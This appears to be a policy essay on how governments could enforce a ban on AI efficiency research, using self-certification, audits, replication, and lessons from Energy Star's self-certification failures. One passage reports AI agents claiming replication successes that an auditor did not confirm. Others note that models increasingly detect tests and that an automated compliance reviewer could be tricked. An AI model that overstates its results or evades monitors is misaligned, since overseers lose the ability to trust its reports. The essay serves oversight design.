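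If the law requires knowledge of the gain, researchers commit no crime until they have seen a gain above the threshold and continued the work. This is fair, but it rewards people who avoid measuring the gain. Governments could prevent that by requiring the standard test at fixed points in a project and penalizing anyone who skips it, whatever the gain would have been.

Recklessness is harder to apply. Someone who tests one idea with a 5% chance of producing a restricted method may not be reckless, but a manager who approves 20 such ideas knows that at least one will probably produce one. A criminal trial would depend on expert testimony about the original chances, which nobody can check unless the laboratory registered them beforehand.

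Scher and colleagues don't say which of these mental states their agreement requires. They do suggest that governments consider treating it as a crime against humanity if a researcher "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Their ordinary penalties depend on the severity of the violation, and "severity" could mean the size of the gain or the researcher's degree of blame. An accidental gain of 10 does far more damage than a deliberate gain of 2.1, but the person responsible for the smaller one deserves the heavier sentence. Governments could base containment on the size of the gain and punishment on conduct:

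| Conduct | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Registers the work, gets an unexpected result, stops and reports | Secrecy order, no penalty |
| Fails to register or skips a required test | Fine, whatever the gain |
| Sees a gain above the threshold and continues or hides it | Criminal charge |
| Sets out to exceed the threshold | Criminal charge, even if the attempt fails |

The fine in the second row would apply regardless of intent. It would address the objection about fair notice, because anyone can avoid the fine by filing a plan and running a test. It also resembles the liability for risky precursors that *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* recommends.

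### Advance rulings

Researchers who are unsure could ask for a ruling before they begin. The MIRI agreement assigns such questions to the Research Controls division but doesn't specify whether the answers are binding. A useful ruling would protect a researcher who followed the plan exactly as described from liability, even if the gain turned out to be 3. The agency could still keep the method secret, and the ruling wouldn't make a dangerous method lawful to use.

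The agency cannot predict gains any better than the researchers can, and it might refuse every project to protect itself. Requiring it to meet deadlines and give written reasons would make blanket refusal harder. The agency could also approve an uncertain project in stages, starting with a run too small to produce a finished method.

A larger problem is that the requests contain valuable ideas. Every member state sends a representative to the Research Controls division, so a company that asked about its 20 best ideas might be describing them to foreign competitors. The agency's files would become a catalog of promising ways to make AI more efficient. A domestic agency could answer most requests and send the division only each project's category and the decision, but other governments would then have to trust its judgment.

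### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects anyone who meets a list of conditions. Researchers could qualify by registering their plan, running the required tests, stopping at the trigger, reporting within 24 hours and keeping the result secret. Unlike an advance ruling, a safe harbor requires no judgment about a particular idea, so it would suit routine work and automated searches.

If the law excuses accidental discoveries, a laboratory could collect restricted methods through a series of supposed accidents. The understanding on nuclear tests suggests limiting the number of accidents and looking for a pattern. If a laboratory tests 20 ideas a year, each with a 5% chance of producing a restricted method, it has about an 8% chance of three or more accidents in a year. If it secretly chooses ideas with a 25% chance, the chance of three or more is 91%. A limit of two accidents a year would therefore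 catch most laboratories that were seeking restricted methods, but an honest laboratory would also exceed it about once every 13 years.

An honest laboratory shouldn't face prosecution for a run of bad luck, so a third accident should lead to a review and a pause in new permits instead of a criminal charge. The limit on accidents should also depend on how many ideas a laboratory tests. An honest laboratory that tests 100 ideas a year, each with a 5% chance of an accident, would expect five accidents. That many restricted methods would be unacceptable even if all were found by accident, and the agency should then permit fewer experiments.

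## Should researchers certify their own results, or should others replicate them?

A duty to stop and report depends on a measurement of capability gain, usually made by the laboratory that found the method. The law could rely on that measurement or require someone else to repeat the experiment. Self-certification avoids the expense of a second experiment and keeps the method inside the laboratory, but it leaves the measurement to people who benefit from a particular result.

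### How a restriction changes incentives

Near the threshold, a restriction would reverse the usual incentive to report large gains. Under a threshold of 2, a laboratory could publish and use a method with a gain of 1.9 but not one with a gain of 2.1, so it would benefit from a low result.

A laboratory could get a low result without inventing any data. Suppose a method has a true gain of 2.1, and losses vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats around a baseline of 3.0. If the laboratory ran the method ten times and submitted only the worst run, it would typically report a gain of about 1.93. Careless tuning could hide a much larger gain.

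Below the threshold, researchers would still have a reason to overstate their gains, because larger gains impress customers and colleagues, so reported gains might cluster just under 2. An agency that received 40 reports of gains between 1.8 and 2 but only five between 2 and 2.2 would have reason to be suspicious. But honest laboratories could produce a similar pattern by stopping work when a gain approached the limit, and the pattern wouldn't show which of the 40 reports were false.

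A commenter on the 0.2 OOMs/year proposal suggested capping the yearly rise in benchmark scores and argued that researchers would still report their results accurately. Teams already compare their models on these benchmarks, and journals would refuse papers that exceeded the limit, so the commenter thought nobody would gain by cheating. The exception was a developer that wanted to get ahead of everyone else in secret, but the commenter considered that risk unavoidable anyway.

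This argument applies to exaggeration but not to understatement. If a journal would refuse a paper reporting a gain of 2.3, the researchers could get it published by reporting 1.9. Rivals can check a public model's benchmark scores, but a compute-equivalent gain also depends on how much compute the developer used. A company that claimed to have used twice as much compute as it did would halve its apparent gain. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could check such claims for training runs above 10²² FLOP but not for smaller ones. A company that kept its method secret would not submit it to a journal.

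### Self-certification step by step

A law based on self-certification could work as follows:

1. The agency publishes a standard test that fixes the baseline, the reference compute, the tuning budget and the number of runs.
2. The laboratory runs the test, and several employees sign the result.
3. The laboratory keeps its code, settings and logs, including those from runs it didn't submit.
4. The agency audits a random sample of results.
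5. Anyone who signs a false result or destroys records faces a penalty, whatever the gain was.

Scher discusses a similar use of signatures, in which at least five employees from different divisions would periodically attest that their organization was not doing or planning restricted research. His model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify company accounts personally. He considers attestations cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They would probably work better in an ordinary company, where one of the five might contact the authorities or refuse to sign.

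The third step matters most for honest measurement, because an auditor who can see all ten runs will notice that the laboratory submitted the worst. Scher suggests keeping meeting notes, code changes and records of what the chips were doing, so that inspectors could compare these records with the products a company releases. A cryptographically signed ledger of the code would make later changes easy to detect. He expects companies to accept record-keeping more readily than resident auditors, though records provide weaker evidence.

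Random audits deter repeated cheating better than they deter a single lie. If the agency audits 10% of results, a laboratory that falsifies ten of them has about a 35% chance that none of the ten will be audited, compared with a 90% chance for a laboratory that falsifies only its most important result.

### What happened to Energy Star

The US government once relied heavily on self-certification for Energy Star, its label for energy-efficient products. For most products, manufacturers did the testing and sent the government the results. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested this system undercover and reported what it found in *Energy Star Program* (2010). Its investigators created four fake companies, applied for the label for 20 products that didn't exist, and received it for 15 of them.

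One of the 15 was a gasoline-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator. Its energy figures were plausible, and officials confirmed that probably nobody had read the description. Another was a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than any other on the list. Officials questioned the figure, then accepted an email from the fake company confirming it.

Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. Officials rejected two of the four after checking with the independent organizations. For the third, an air cleaner, they asked the company whether it met a safety standard and accepted the answer without checking it. They hadn't answered the fourth application when the investigation ended. The requirement therefore worked only when officials checked with the independent organization. The threat of prosecution was also weak, since only some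 of the forms mentioned the law against false statements, and those cited the wrong part of the US Code.

GAO didn't test whether later inspections would have caught the fake products, but such inspections were rare. According to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested no labeled products from 1992 to 2001 and only 244 models from 2002 to 2009. By 2009, more than 40,000 models qualified for the label.

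The government replaced self-certification in January 2011. Before a product can carry the Energy Star label, a recognized laboratory now has to test it and a certification body has to review the results. Certification bodies also retest products already on sale. The program's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities* allows EPA to nominate up to half of the products for retesting, and the certification bodies choose the rest at random. For some products, such as boilers, they must retest at least 10% of models each year.

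Certification bodies retested 1,218 models in 2023, and Energy Star (2024) reports that 94% complied. EPA disqualified 74 products. We can't tell from these figures how much the reform helped, because EPA did so little testing before it. The compliance rate among all labeled products may also be higher than 94%, since EPA can nominate more products for testing from manufacturers with past failures.

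Manufacturers in the Energy Star program want to overstate their products' efficiency, whereas AI laboratories would want to understate the efficiency of their methods. Some of the Energy Star rules would still be useful. Manufacturers can't choose which unit the inspectors test, and inspectors take it from a shop or warehouse where possible. An AI laboratory could submit a weakened version of its method, so inspectors should take the code from the laboratory's own files, preferably the version it uses to train its models.

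Energy Star also treats small failures differently from large ones. For products that qualified based on several samples, inspectors select four units and test one. If that unit misses the standard by less than 5%, they stop testing. If it misses by more, they test the other three and use statistics to decide whether the product fails.

Manufacturers complained to GAO about the cost of third-party testing and the lack of independent review of EPA's decisions. GAO recommended that EPA consider whether to introduce such a review. Independent review would matter more for AI research, because a ban on research is much more serious than the loss of a label.

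### Replication and disagreement

To have its work replicated, a laboratory would submit its code, data and settings. The agency would run the baseline and the new method on the same type of machine, give both the same tuning budget, and use new seeds for the final runs. Fixed hardware makes results easier to reproduce. Zhao, Magka and colleagues reran past NanoGPT speedrun records on their own eight-H100 machines and got almost exactly the original times (*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, 2025).

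The agency and the laboratory will sometimes get different results. Suppose the laboratory certifies a gain of 1.7 and the agency measures 2.2. The agency should rerun the method with the laboratory's exact settings rather than average the two results. Averaging would put the method just below a threshold of 2, which would be wrong if the agency had simply found better settings. If the rerun also gives 1.7, the laboratory probably reported its result honestly, but the agency should still classify the method by the higher gain. If the rerun gives 2.2, the laboratory's report was wrong, and investigators should examine its records.

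If the agency measures a smaller gain than the laboratory reported, it should usually accept the laboratory's figure, because the replication team may have failed to make the method work properly. The agency rarely needs to replicate a result that a laboratory certifies as above the threshold, because a laboratory has little reason to exaggerate a gain that makes its own work illegal. The agency can accept the figure and contain the method.

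### What one replication would cost

A run of 10²² FLOP takes about 2,880 H100-hours. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026), a study of AI agents that replicate research, priced an H100 at $2 an hour, so one run costs about $5,760. If the agency runs each method four times and spends as much compute as two more runs on tuning each one, the total is equivalent to 12 full runs.

| Size of each run | H100-hours per run | Cost per run | Cost of 12 runs |
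|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.9 | $6 | $70 |
| 10²² FLOP | 2,880 | $5,760 | $69,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 288,000 | $576,000 | $6.9 million |

These figures cover only the chips, and they would double if an H100 cost $4 an hour. Results close to the threshold would also cost more to check. Distinguishing a gain of 2 from one of 2.2 at 10²² FLOP takes 10 to 37 runs per method by the earlier sample-size formula, depending on how much the loss varies between seeds. With the same tuning, that would cost between $140,000 and $450,000. Reusing the agency's existing baseline runs could save almost half.

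At $69,000 each, 300 replications a year would cost about $21 million, which a government could easily afford. For comparison, the federal budget for Energy Star was about $60 million in 2011.

### Keeping the method secret

Replication teaches the method to more people. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure, and a tester could remember one without copying a file. A company would also worry that the tester might later work for a competitor.

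Inspectors could reduce both risks by watching the laboratory run the test on its own machines. When Energy Star ended self-certification, it still let manufacturers use their own unaccredited laboratories if they took part in a program of witnessed or supervised testing, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*. In a witnessed test of an AI method, the inspector would choose the version of the code and supply the random seeds just before the runs began. The code would stay at the laboratory, but the laboratory would still control most of the tuning.

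An automated reviewer could check parts of the test that inspectors aren't allowed to see. Scher suggests using AI to screen all the code at high-risk organizations and report only what is relevant to compliance, such as a new training algorithm, without revealing proprietary details. The same reviewer could confirm that the baseline and the new method differ only in the ways the laboratory has declared. Inspectors would still need to know that the reviewer had examined the right code every time and that nobody had tricked it into missing something.

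### Can AI agents replicate research?

AI agents could make replication cheaper and reduce the number of people who learn each method, but early results were poor. Zhao, Magka and their team gave agents the training program behind one speedrun record and asked them to reproduce the next improvement. Agents based on early-2025 models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, struggled even when given detailed descriptions of the change.

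Salunkhe and colleagues tested four newer agents on 100 papers from the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. They chose one result from each paper in advance and gave each agent limited chip time to reproduce it. When code, data and trained models had been released, the best agent succeeded on 41% of papers. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model, and to 15% when it also had to write the code. An agency that received code and data but trained every model itself would be closest to the 27% case.

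The agents also misjudged their own work. They claimed success in 128 of the 400 attempts, but an AI auditor that examined the logs and outputs confirmed only 73 successes. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes when the auditor found ten, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19 when the auditor found 27. An agency would therefore need to check the evidence from each run instead of accepting an agent's conclusion.

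The study may underestimate what agents can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and no human tried to reproduce the papers on the same machines, so some of the failures may be due to problems in the papers. They report that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun code that is already known to work. An agency could make replication more like CORE-Bench by requiring laboratories to submit working code in a standard format.

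Stronger agents have also struggled with harder tasks. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten configurations of frontier agents on 93 tasks from 12 areas of science. The best configuration earned 59% of the available partial credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the results. Agents often built plausible models and ran simulations but were weakest at validating their results.

Different people using agents can also disagree. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from another major conference. They fully reproduced 266, but independent teams got conflicting results on 242. Missing code or data and small-scale tests made the work harder.

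Under a restriction, a failed replication could be dangerous because it may look like a small gain. If an agent implements a method badly, it might measure a gain of 1.1 when the true gain is 2.4, and an agency that trusted the result would permit the method. The agency should therefore accept a low measurement only if the agent has first reproduced the laboratory's own results. The agency can give more weight to a high measurement if the baseline was well tuned. Attempts in Salunkhe's study cost an average of $12.21, so the agency could afford to have several agents try each method independently.

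The agency would have to run these agents on its own machines, since sending code to a commercial AI service would give another company access to the code. The agency might also need a legal exemption, because Scher discusses preventing the development of AI systems that can automate restricted research, and a good replication agent might be one of them.

### Finding results that nobody submits

A laboratory that hides a method avoids both certification and replication. To find such methods, Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside selected organizations, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Resident auditors could attend meetings and compare the laboratory's experiments with the results it submits. They would learn many trade secrets, so companies would probably accept them less readily than occasional inspections.

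Inspectors could also test finished models for unexplained improvements. Suppose a company declares no new methods but uses 10²³ FLOP to train a model that performs like a baseline trained with 3 × 10²³. This suggests a hidden threefold gain, but the company may instead have trained the model on questions similar to those in the test. Scher concludes that such evaluations can only show a need for further investigation. Researchers can't reliably predict how compute, data and methods affect a model's abilities, and models are increasingly able to detect tests. Evaluators also need access to the model, so they can't detect an entirely secret project.

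Some restricted methods may come from safety research. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, on safety. Because it is hard to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable, the project would prefer companies to publish the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then also help its competitors.

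As an alternative, the AI Futures Project suggests having auditors verify that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the required share of compute based on the estimated gains.

This alternative would work better than publication under an agreement that restricts research, because publication would give everyone the restricted method. Suppose a safety team studying how to monitor models finds a way to train them with 40% less compute. An auditor could recognize a possible gain of about 1.7 and require the standard test, even though the team wasn't trying to improve efficiency. But without a test, the auditor's estimate would only be a forecast.

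### Replicating only some results

In a mixed system, an agency would accept laboratories' own certification of most results and replicate the ones most likely to matter. Suppose laboratories certify 1,000 results a year as below a threshold of 2, including 100 between 1.5 and 2, and each replication costs $69,000. The last two columns of the table give the chance that the agency replicates a method whose true gain is 2.4 but whose laboratory falsely certifies it as 1.9 or 1.2.

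| System | Replications a year | Cost | Falsely certified as 1.9 | Falsely certified as 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 100 | $6.9 million | 10% | 10% |
| Only results of 1.5 or more | 100 | $6.9 million | 100% | 0% |
| Results of 1.5 or more, and 10% of the rest | 190 | $13 million | 100% | 10% |
| All results | 1,000 | $69 million | 100% | 100% |

Replicating only results near the threshold would catch many honest errors, such as a method that seems to have a gain of 1.9 because its developers tuned it badly. But a dishonest laboratory could avoid replication by reporting 1.2. Adding random checks would close part of this gap for about $6 million, and the agency could choose some of the results to check deliberately instead of at random, as EPA does. Replicating everything would cost more than five times as much as this combination and reveal every method to outsiders.

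The agency could also rerun all 1,000 submissions at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would cost about $70,000 a year in chip time. This would catch laboratories whose code doesn't produce the results they signed, but not those that submit deliberately poor settings or methods that help only at larger scales.

The agency should pay for replications itself. If a laboratory had to pay $69,000 whenever it certified a gain of 1.5 or more, it would have an incentive to report a gain just below 1.5.
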